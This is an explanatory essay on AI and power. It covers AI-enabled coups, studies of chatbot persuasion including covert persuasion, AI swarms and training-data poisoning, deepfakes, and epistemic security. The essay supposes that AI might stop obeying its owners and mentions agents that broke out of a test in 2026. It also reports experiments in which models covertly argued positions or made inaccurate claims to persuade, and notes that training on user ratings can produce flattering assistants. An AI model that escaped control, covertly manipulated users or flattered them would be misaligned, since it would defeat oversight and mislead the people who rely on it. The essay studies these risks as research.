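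Slow adoption of AI would give institutions more time. Armies take years to buy and test equipment, and many will hesitate to trust AI with weapons. Until AI has replaced most soldiers and officials, anyone plotting a coup will still need human help. Amodei, writing about jobs rather than coups, accepts that many organisations will take years to adopt AI, but says this will only delay the effects.

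Competition could shorten that time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will come to see human operators as slow and expensive, and that keeping them may look irresponsible if an enemy has automated. It also asks whether military AI can leave room for the kind of human disobedience that has helped prevent nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues recount the best-known case. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked the captain out of it.

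Slow adoption of AI helps only if everyone adopts it slowly. If courts, legislatures and newspapers take ten years to use AI well while a small group inside a company or a ministry takes one, the delay increases that group's advantage. Hadshar therefore suggests giving legislators and auditors access to the best systems as well.

People plotting to seize power may also fear their own AI. A dictator who has dismissed the army has nobody to turn to if the AI stops obeying, and the agents that broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 gave everyone a reason to take that possibility seriously. Hadshar thinks such distrust could deter some attempts to seize power and slow the spread of AI in general. But it would deter cautious people more than reckless ones, and it would weaken as AI became more reliably obedient. More obedient AI would be less likely to escape human control, but plotters could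 also rely on it more.

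## Can AI change the beliefs of whole populations?

AI can change people's minds in conversation more effectively than champion debaters can, but there is little sign yet that it has changed what a whole population believes. Outside experiments, few people have the long, focused conversations that work best, and most of the effect fades within months. Still, a shift of one percentage point can decide a close election, and the owners of popular AI assistants already have an audience that a political campaign would have to pay to reach.

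The lay fear of irresistible propaganda combines three claims: AI persuades individuals well, they don't notice it doing so, and the effects add up across a society. Experiments strongly support the first claim but give much less support to the second. Nobody has directly measured the effect on a society.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The typical version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message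 the model wrote.

The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the difference:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| A second program that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
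| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

Much of the persuasion came from factual claims. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could test was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Some techniques that political campaigners admire, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, were less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

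The weak effect of personal information counts against the idea of irresistible propaganda tailored to each voter. But these chatbots had fairly little information about their users, only each person's starting opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine further details such as age and party. Nobody has run a comparable test of the AI companion that Amodei imagines, which would have years of information about its user.

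The most persuasive models also tended to be the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that accuracy was a particular problem when chatbots supported right-wing positions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

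In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), language models discussed conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise belief in a theory as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information made them far worse at promoting the theories. That makes sense if facts persuade people, because few facts support a false theory. The same instruction would restrain a model much less in an argument about taxes or immigration, where each side has plenty of facts to cite.

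### AI against champion debaters

A persuasive model may still be no better than a good human advocate. To test this, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited three groups of people likely to be persuasive: the best of 1,154 entrants in a tournament, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

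| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost.

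AI won largely because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. This suggests AI's lead might be smaller in speech, since a debater can say more than 200 words in a minute and a half.

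Participants' sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. AI was also better at raising money. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

### Persuasion that people don't notice

The participants in these experiments could tell that someone was arguing with them, even if they didn't know whether it was a human, whereas voters in the lay scenario never realise that anyone is trying to influence them.

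In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

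Secrecy seems to prevent a persuader from using what works best, a long conversation full of facts about the subject. An assistant that answered a question about a household budget with thirty claims about tax policy would soon arouse suspicion. The experiment doesn't show that covert argument is less persuasive than open argument when both spend the same time on a policy, since the policy may have come up only occasionally. But a real covert campaign would also have to limit how often it raised its subject to avoid suspicion.

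Studies conflict on how much a persuader gains by hiding its aims. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues, by an estimated 2 points or more, although a simpler label had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief warning also reduced persuasion. One possible explanation is that strong evidence against a conspiracy theory remains strong whoever presents it, whereas people have good reason to discount a policy argument when they learn that it is deliberately one-sided.

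A hidden persuader may therefore avoid some resistance, but the result of Velez and colleagues suggests that it loses far more influence than it gains, because it has to wait for the right subject to come up. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

### From individuals to a society

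The effect on a whole population depends on how many people hear the argument, how far it moves each of them and how much of the change lasts:

*change in public opinion = share reached × effect on each person × share of the effect that lasts*

Suppose an open AI campaign reaches 10% of a country's adults and moves them by 21 points, and 40% of that change lasts. Public opinion then shifts by 0.10 × 21 × 0.40 = 0.84 points, which means about eight in every thousand adults have changed sides.

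The 10% is invented, and the other two numbers come from different experiments. The 21 points is the effect of the open conversation on one economic policy. The 40% comes from the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. That 40% looks too high for longer periods. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked with AI or the human experts, typically ten months earlier. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original, and the experts' effect was no longer detectable.

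The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Imagined case | Share reached | Effect, in points | Share that lasts | Change in public opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration, after a month | 10% | 21 | 40% | 0.84 |
| The same campaign, after ten months | 10% | 21 | 14% | 0.29 |
| An open conversation with every adult, after ten months | 100% | 21 | 14% | 2.9 |
| A covertly biased assistant that half the country still uses | 50% | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |

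Even if an AI had a long conversation with every adult in the country, public opinion would be only about three points different ten months later. That could matter a great deal in politics, but it is far from the total control people fear.

If a campaign repeated its conversations with the same 10% every month, and 40% of the earlier gains survived from month to month, the shift would level off at 2.1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 3.5 points just after each round. This generously assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, even though the people who are easiest to persuade will already have changed their views. Opponents can also run campaigns, and the net shift then depends on the difference between the two sides' effects.

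The formula also leaves out what people pass on to others. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations with AI. The posts improved greatly when the AI had argued against a conspiracy theory but changed little when it had argued for one. If people do the same on real platforms, word of mouth would help accurate persuasion more than false persuasion.

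### Attention and loyalty

In persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to listen. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, and argues that it is hard to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. According to Simon, it estimates that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, changing the minds of 1% of 150 million voters would cost roughly $70 million to $110 million instead of $150 million. Campaigns would welcome the saving, but it wouldn't give them a new power.

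The US midterm elections of November 2026 offered a test of AI persuasion outside the laboratory. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that experimented with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that in one campaign 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 21 points and 40% of that change had lasted, average opinion among the targeted voters would have shifted by 0.14 points.

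Tadepalli also notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence against AI persuasion than it looks, because the money mostly went on advertisements rather than conversations, which are what work in experiments. The Republicans might also have done worse without the advertisements. Polls that can miss by four points can't reveal an effect of half a point, so the midterms make a very large effect unlikely but provide little evidence about a small one.

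Foreign governments have not had much success either. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, published in 2024, none of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such material spreads. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and clumsy operations are easier to catch.

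Loyalty to a candidate seems harder for a chatbot to shift than an opinion about a policy. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with over 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump, Kamala Harris's voters moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale. That is less than half the typical effect on policy issues, and few of these people can have changed their vote, since someone who moves from 5 to 9 is still a firm Harris supporter.

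Prior opinions on policy gave people less protection against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after discussing it with AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who discussed it with the various groups of humans. AI would probably be more useful to a government that wanted public support for a new law than to a party that wanted its opponents' votes.

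### Close elections

A small shift can be enough to win an election. Each voter who changes sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so a shift of 0.84 points changes the gap between two candidates by 1.68 points. In 2024 Trump won Wisconsin by less than one point.

Votes are harder to change than opinions on a policy, so the real effect of the imagined campaign would be smaller. But a campaign can concentrate on undecided voters in the few places that will decide the result, and it may reach far more than 10% of them. The other side will target the same voters and may well have the same tools.

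Deciding an election this way would take much less influence than controlling what a population believes. The losing side would keep its opinions, its newspapers and its chance to win next time. The danger grows if the winner then uses the office to prevent fair elections, and propaganda becomes one of a regime's tools.

### Control of the assistants people rely on

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so the owner of a popular one already has the audience that a campaign would have to find. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build these systems could gain power even if everyone had equal access to the models, because the companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

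The experiment on covert persuasion by Velez and colleagues is reassuring about one way of abusing that power. An assistant that slips in arguments about a single policy might shift its users' views by a point in two months. But an owner could slant answers on many subjects at once, and an assistant can also mislead by leaving things out. Someone who gets the news from an AI summary won't notice a missing story. The experiment tested covert arguments, so it didn't measure the effect of years of selective information.

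An assistant's slant would be hard to keep secret. Employees could reveal the instructions behind it, and outsiders could ask several assistants the same question and compare the answers. Both checks are weaker where one company dominates the market or where a government controls every assistant people are allowed to use.

### Swarms of fake accounts

Fake accounts can influence people without winning an argument. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. Under this definition, the agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts tended to repeat the same text on a schedule, which helped platforms find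 them, whereas each member of a swarm could have its own style and history.

AI-written opinions would influence people mainly by creating a false consensus. People treat their neighbours' opinions as evidence, usually with good reason, because a thousand people who reached the same view separately are unlikely all to be wrong. But if one operator wrote all thousand opinions, together they are no better evidence than one opinion, and a reader who can't tell will give them far too much weight. The experiments with chatbots did not test this effect, so their results don't put an upper limit on how strong it could be.

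A swarm could also do damage without changing anyone's opinion. It could send a journalist or politician so much abuse that they withdrew from public life, varying the messages to look like spontaneous anger. It might even target language models by planting text in their training data. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, and Schroeder and colleagues think the articles are meant to be collected for training language models. If so, outsiders could influence an AI assistant without its owner's help.

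Most of this is prediction. The best-studied earlier campaign, Russia's operation on Twitter around the 2016 US election, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators were expensive and slow to learn from their mistakes, and that AI removes those limits. AI would certainly make posts cheaper, but a million posts that reach only people who already agree will not change many minds. A swarm of AI-run accounts would still have to get past the platforms' ranking systems and get strangers' attention. Platforms also have a commercial reason to act before their users leave, although fake activity can inflate the figures they show advertisers.

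### Power without a takeover

Some people who study the long-term risks of AI think persuasion tools could shift power even if no machine or dictator seized it. Kokotajlo (2020) opened *Persuasion Tools*, a post he labelled as speculation, by quoting Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk. Dai expected systems that could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. Kokotajlo argued that political and religious movements would use persuasion tools to recruit outsiders and keep members from leaving. Because some movements would have better tools than others, the world could end up with fewer and stronger ideologies.

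He thought that persuasion tools would probably improve slowly, that defences would improve too, and that society's collective reasoning would get somewhat worse rather than suddenly collapse. He considered even a modest decline an existential risk factor, because a society that reasons badly is worse at noticing and solving every other problem.

A related argument is that AI could change people's beliefs more through long relationships than through eloquence. People are hard to sway in a short meeting with a stranger, as one would expect, since humans have always had to deal with liars. Friends and partners influence them much more, over years. AI companions, tutors and assistants could come to hold a similar place in people's lives, and their designers could then keep people within one set of beliefs. Parents might allow their children to use only an AI that shared the family's religion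 or politics, for fear of what a rival's AI would teach them. AI could also entrench beliefs without anyone intending it. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings may end up with one that tells all users that what they already believe is right.

The experiments provide little evidence about the danger that AI could make people's opinions stop changing, because they measure how far AI can shift an opinion. Even a study that found no change in people's beliefs would not rule this out. To test it, researchers would have to spend years following people who use AI companions and see whether they change their minds less often than others do.

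It is also unclear who would gain. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model that can run on a laptop and added the program that picks the most persuasive reply. The model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an expensive commercial model of the time. Charities, protest movements and extremists could all afford that. If nearly everyone can have a persuasive AI, having one will not give any group much of an advantage, and influence will depend more on who controls the platforms and assistants through which people hear arguments.

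## Could fabricated content destroy shared truth?

Fabricated content can make recordings much weaker evidence, but there is little sign that it has yet destroyed people's ability to agree on facts. Politicians win back some support by calling a true story fake, though in experiments from 2021 and 2022 this seldom worked when people had watched the scandal on video. There is no good evidence that deepfakes changed any election result in 2024, and Americans find it about as easy to know whether information is true as they did in 2024. Specialists mostly fear that societies will get worse at handling crises, while lay people tend to imagine a collapse.

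### Deception, denial and withdrawal

Fabricated content could damage shared truth in three ways. People could believe in events that never happened. Guilty people could escape blame by calling real evidence fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. People could also stop trying to find out what is true.

Fabricated content can deceive people. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their skill. Outside the laboratory, people have other clues, such as who posted a video and whether anyone else reported the event.

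A fake can also do harm when nobody believes it. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) quotes a Reddit user who asked for a faked sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya. The user wrote, "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done".

Deception depends on public trust, so one remedy is to make people more suspicious, but that can also make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. In 2022 the political scientists John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported that warning voters about deepfakes did not help them spot fakes but did lead them to doubt real videos.

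### How fakes weaken a true recording

Suppose someone accuses a politician of taking a bribe. Before seeing any video, a voter thinks there is a 10% chance the accusation is true. If it is true, there is a 90% chance that a video of the bribe turns up. How much a video should change the voter's mind depends on how often a false accusation comes with a convincing fake.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 accusations like this one, 100 are true, and 90 of those come with a real video. The other 900 are false. If 1% of the false ones come with a convincing fake, there are nine fakes, so 90 of the 99 videos are real and the voter should be 91% sure of the bribe. If 30% do, there are 270 fakes, so only 90 of the 360 videos are real and the voter should be 25% sure. The additional fakes make the real videos much less convincing, even though the real videos are as good as before.

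This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that the accusation is true once a video has appeared:

*P(true, given video) = P(video if true) × P(true) ÷ [P(video if true) × P(true) + P(video if false) × P(false)]*

With 1% fakes, this is 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.91. The table adds two more voters, a supporter who starts out 2% sure that the politician took the bribe and an opponent who starts out 50% sure:

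| Share of false accusations that come with a convincing fake | Supporter, 2% sure before the video | Undecided voter, 10% sure before | Opponent, 50% sure before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 16% | 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 6% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% | 50% |

When fakes are rare, the supporter and the opponent move closer together after watching the video, since both conclude that the politician probably took the bribe. With 30% fakes, they move from 48 points apart to 69, although both have seen the same video and reasoned correctly. People can therefore lose a shared truth without anyone being foolish or dishonest about the evidence. In the bottom row, false accusations come with a video as often as true ones do, so the video is not evidence either way.

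How often people fake recordings depends on motive as well as technology, so fakes most weaken recordings as evidence of the events that people most want to lie about. Many people would like to fake footage of a presidential candidate taking a bribe a week before an election. Hardly anyone would bother to fake footage of a minor traffic accident, so such footage will remain good evidence however good the software becomes.

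### Restoring a recording's value

Evidence about where a video came from can undo much of this damage. Some cameras attach a digital signature to each recording, which identifies the device and shows whether anyone has altered the file since. Suppose 80% of real videos and 2% of fakes pass such a provenance check. If the video of the bribe passes, the undecided voter's belief rises from 25% to 93%.

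If the video fails the provenance check, belief that it is real drops to 6%. That would be unfair to a witness who filmed a real bribe on an old phone that adds no signature. Provenance checks protect the public from fakes, but they also cast doubt on genuine footage from people whose equipment doesn't support them, and this problem shrinks only as the technology becomes universal.

A trusted source can also help the voter judge whether the video is real. Journalists can question the person who filmed the scene, compare the buildings and weather with other records, and ask what happened before and after. If a newsroom publishes 70% of the real videos it receives and 5% of the fakes, publication raises the voter's confidence that this one is real from 25% to 82%. If the video also passes the provenance check, and the two checks make their mistakes independently, the voter can be more than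 99% sure.

These percentages are invented, and the newsroom's percentage is useful only for people who accept it. A voter who thinks the newsroom would publish a fake as readily as a real video learns nothing about whether a video is real from the newsroom's decision to publish it.

### Did people ever trust the camera alone?

The philosopher Rini argues that recordings serve as a backstop for testimony, which is what people know because somebody told them. Sometimes a recording corrects a lie directly. President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his office proved that he had and he resigned. More often, she thinks, recordings work indirectly. People who know that a camera may have caught an event have a reason to describe it honestly, even if they are not honest by nature.

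Rini fears a series of "backstop crises", in which an important recording appears, its subject calls it a deepfake, and experts argue for weeks without settling the matter. After a few of these, people would stop treating any recording as decisive. Witnesses would then have less reason to be careful, because they could dismiss any recording that contradicted them. She considers this a greater danger than deception.

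Her argument depends on a difference between paintings and photographs, which she illustrates with a painting and a photograph of Queen Victoria's Pekingese, Looty. Someone who learns about Looty from the painting has to trust the painter's skill and honesty. The photograph seems to show the dog directly, much as eyesight would. If deepfakes become common, a video will be more like the painting and only as reliable as whoever made it. It could then no longer serve as an independent check on what people say.

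The philosopher Don Fallis, also writing in 2020, argued that videos carry less information as fakes become more common. A video carries a lot of information if it would rarely exist unless the event it shows had happened. The table above shows an example of this loss. Fallis sees it as a change of degree, while Rini thinks videos become a different kind of evidence.

An obvious objection is that people have long known about doctored photographs and still trust one another. Rini replies that moving pictures grip people more than still ones, and that AI helps a faker respond to challenges. Someone who doubts a video can ask for another from a different angle, which used to be strong confirmation, but a faker with AI can supply that too. When Photoshop made photographs doubtful, people could fall back on video. "We're falling down one ledge at a time", she said in Axios' *Philosophers tackle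 deepfakes* (2019), and she wasn't sure people would have anything to fall back on after video.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that people never relied on the camera alone. A thermometer is trustworthy because people design, make and maintain it properly, and a news photograph is trustworthy because the profession punishes photographers who alter their pictures. On this view, deceptive deepfakes are a new way to break the rules of a practice, and people were already breaking those rules in other ways, so deepfakes reduce trust without changing its basis.

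The history he recounts supports his argument. Photographers combined negatives from the 1840s onwards. In 1869, after the trial of a man who sold photographs of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, Eugène Appert pasted the heads of Paris revolutionaries onto actors' bodies to make it look as if they were committing atrocities. In 1898, film-makers passed off toy boats as warships in the Spanish-American War, and an editor wrote that "everybody" faked. Faking became less common in newspapers as press photographers developed a professional identity based on accuracy and used "faker" as an insult.

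This history shows that trust in images can survive a lot of fakery, but the recovery took decades and relied on newspapers that could refuse to print a picture. Today anyone can publish a video to millions of people without belonging to a profession that would punish them for faking it. His claim that most deepfakes are crude and hard to make is also out of date. He cited a video from 2022 in which the Ukrainian president's head sat off-centre on his neck, but software can now produce convincing clips from a typed description.

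Other philosophers also doubt that the threat is large. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, compares recordings with the signals that animals send, and argues that deepfakes may make false signals more likely while the overall threat remains negligible. Birds, for instance, still benefit from avoiding striped insects even though harmless hoverflies look like wasps. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that deepfakes are not particularly good at producing believable political lies.

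The Bayesian example suggests that Rini and Habgood-Coote disagree less than they seem to. Rini is right that a video with no known origin could become nearly worthless as evidence in a political scandal, but institutions such as the imagined newsroom can restore most of its value, as Habgood-Coote argues. Shared truth would then depend on whether enough people trust the same institutions.

### Does calling real evidence fake work?

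*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments on the effects of false denials, with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a real report of offensive or embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians, two from each party. Some then saw a response, invented for the study, in which the politician falsely called the report fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters.

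Both versions worked against written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim of fakery. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat less hostile.

False claims that a video was a deepfake mostly failed to win politicians support. Only one of four tests found a clear gain, when a politician blamed opponents just after the 2022 elections. The written reports were transcripts of the same clips, so seeing and hearing the politician must have made a difference. The wording of the claims may have contributed too, because calling a video a deepfake, unlike calling a written story false, implies that somebody went to the trouble of making it.

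The liar's dividend may also be older than deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues found that calling a story misinformation won politicians more support than apologising, but could not show that it worked better than a plain denial. Politicians may therefore be getting much the same benefit that liars always have. Or plain denials may work better than they used to because the public has heard so much about fake news.

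In the last experiment, which had the clearest question about belief, 44% of people who saw no response thought the politician had really made the remarks, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a false claim of fakery. The earlier experiments found no clear change in belief, so some participants may have forgiven the politician without deciding that the report was false. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gains.

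Hearing one false claim of fakery did not lower people's trust in the media compared with hearing no response. This is some evidence that such claims don't make people withdraw their trust. But only 23% to 33% of participants trusted the media to begin with, so trust had less room to fall, and real politicians repeat such claims for years.

The result for video is reassuring, but Schiff and colleagues collected their data between February 2021 and November 2022, before convincing video generators were widely available. Their participants seem to have assumed that fake videos were rare, as in the rows of the table with few fakes. If that is why the false claims failed, they will work better as people come to believe that fakes are common.

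Calling a real video fake has already done harm. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents said the video was a deepfake and that he was dead. The video was probably real, but Rini notes that the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

### Fakes in real elections

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the 2024 US presidential race was supposed to be the "first AI election", and experts feared a wave of deepfakes and fake evidence of cheating. One of the serious attempts at deception came in January, when thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary, which he won easily.

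The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that *Wired* magazine collected in 2024. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. Most of the deceptive material would have been cheap to make without AI, using ordinary editing or a voice impersonator. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the false political and social material that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections that year. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and such counts include only the fakes that somebody caught. But a fake seen by millions of people would have attracted reporters and fact-checkers, so probably few of that size escaped notice.

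The best-known attempt to dismiss a real image as fake in that campaign failed. In August 2024 Donald Trump said that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd in a photograph of her arrival in Detroit. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists and supporters had filmed it from many angles. A private conversation with one recording and no witnesses would be much easier to deny.

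Campaigns used far more AI in the US midterm elections of November 2026. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) appeared in early October. Ten days later, *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (Raw Story, 2026) reported a count of more than 220 from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, and said that most of the ads did not tell voters about the AI. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) noted that no federal rule governs the practice.

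The fabricated scenes ranged from plausible to absurd. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) lists defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. Republican campaigns and their allies made most of the ads and used AI to put opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

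These counts don't measure whether voters believed the scenes, and Dale Leal wrote in late October that the ads' effect on the election was still unknown. The midterms also tested only one kind of deception. Viewers know that an attack ad comes from the other side and usually discount it, whereas the lay scenario depends on a fake that looks like independent evidence, such as a leaked recording.

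The ads could do more damage by making voters suspicious of real footage. A voter who has seen dozens of invented scenes, and later learned they were fake, has good reason to assume that fakes are common. That voter will give less weight to the next genuine video of a politician's misconduct, even if no AI ad ever won a vote.

### Do people find it harder to know what is true?

If fakes were destroying shared truth, more people should be saying that they can't tell what is true. In the United States, that hasn't happened. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), published in September, reports a poll of 1,036 adults by a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The centre has asked the same question since 2019:

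| Year | Easy to know whether information is true | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31% | 47% |
| 2020 | 41% | 30% |
| 2024 | 36% | 28% |
| 2026 | 37% | 28% |

Generative AI reached the general public between the second poll and the third. The share of people who find it easy to recognise the truth has risen by only one point since 2024, well within the margin of error of about four points. But the poll measures confidence rather than skill, and people who regularly fall for fakes might well say that they find it easy to know what is true.

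The results for election news look worse. In 2026, 30% found it easy to know whether information about the midterms was true, down from 38% for the 2024 election. Deepfakes are probably not the main reason, because the share who found it easy to learn how to register to vote fell just as much, from 71% to 63%. Midterms get less coverage than presidential elections, which may explain both declines.

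Only 29% said they were extremely or very likely to consider information factual because they had seen a photograph or video of it, compared with 60% for information based on data and 49% for information verified by scientists. Recordings may therefore be a less important backstop for many people than Rini supposes. But some facts, such as an inflation rate, can't be filmed, and people may rely on video more when the question is what a politician said.

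There is more evidence of withdrawal. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults had at some point felt the need to limit news about government and politics because of overload, fatigue or similar reasons. The figure rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% among women but barely changed among men. This is much milder than information collapse, because someone who is tired of the news may still think the truth can be found.

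Americans also disagree about whom to believe. Between 2024 and 2026, as a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in what federal agencies say about the government fell from 72% to 41%, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. If trust in a source depends on who is in power, an official who confirms that a video is real will convince only about half the country. This evidence suggests that party loyalty is a bigger obstacle to shared truth in the United States than the quality of fakes.

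### Epistemic security

Specialists place what lay people fear under the broader concept of epistemic security. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, call a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to how people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. Fakes are only one such threat. Even in a country with no deepfakes, well-meaning people can spread errors as effectively as enemies spread lies, an abundance of information can bury an urgent warning, and close-knit communities can reject whatever contradicts their views.

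In the lay scenario, the flow of reliable information gets worse until society breaks down. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR means global catastrophic risk), argues instead that societies need more epistemic security than they used to because the crises they face are more demanding. She does not claim that the present state is especially dire or that threats will get much worse.

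A society could fail without any collapse of shared truth if it faces a problem that requires more people to believe accurate information. If each person with a disease would infect three others in a population without immunity, about 67% of people must be immune to stop it from spreading. If each would infect six, the figure is 83%. A country where 75% of people believe accurate health advice and get a fully effective vaccine can stop the first disease but not the second, so the same level of confusion is much more dangerous when the disease is more contagious. Because a society could fail in this way, some researchers treat poor epistemic security as an existential risk factor.

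*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes how, in September 2025, 30 experts worked through four imagined crises. In one, hostile states spread exaggerated reports about British banks for months. Thieves then take small sums from real accounts, rumours of a cover-up spread, and deepfakes of trusted people in finance add to the panic. So many customers withdraw their money that one bank needs help from the Treasury, which seems to confirm the rumours. In another crisis, corrupted digital records and evidence that nobody can verify undermine the courts.

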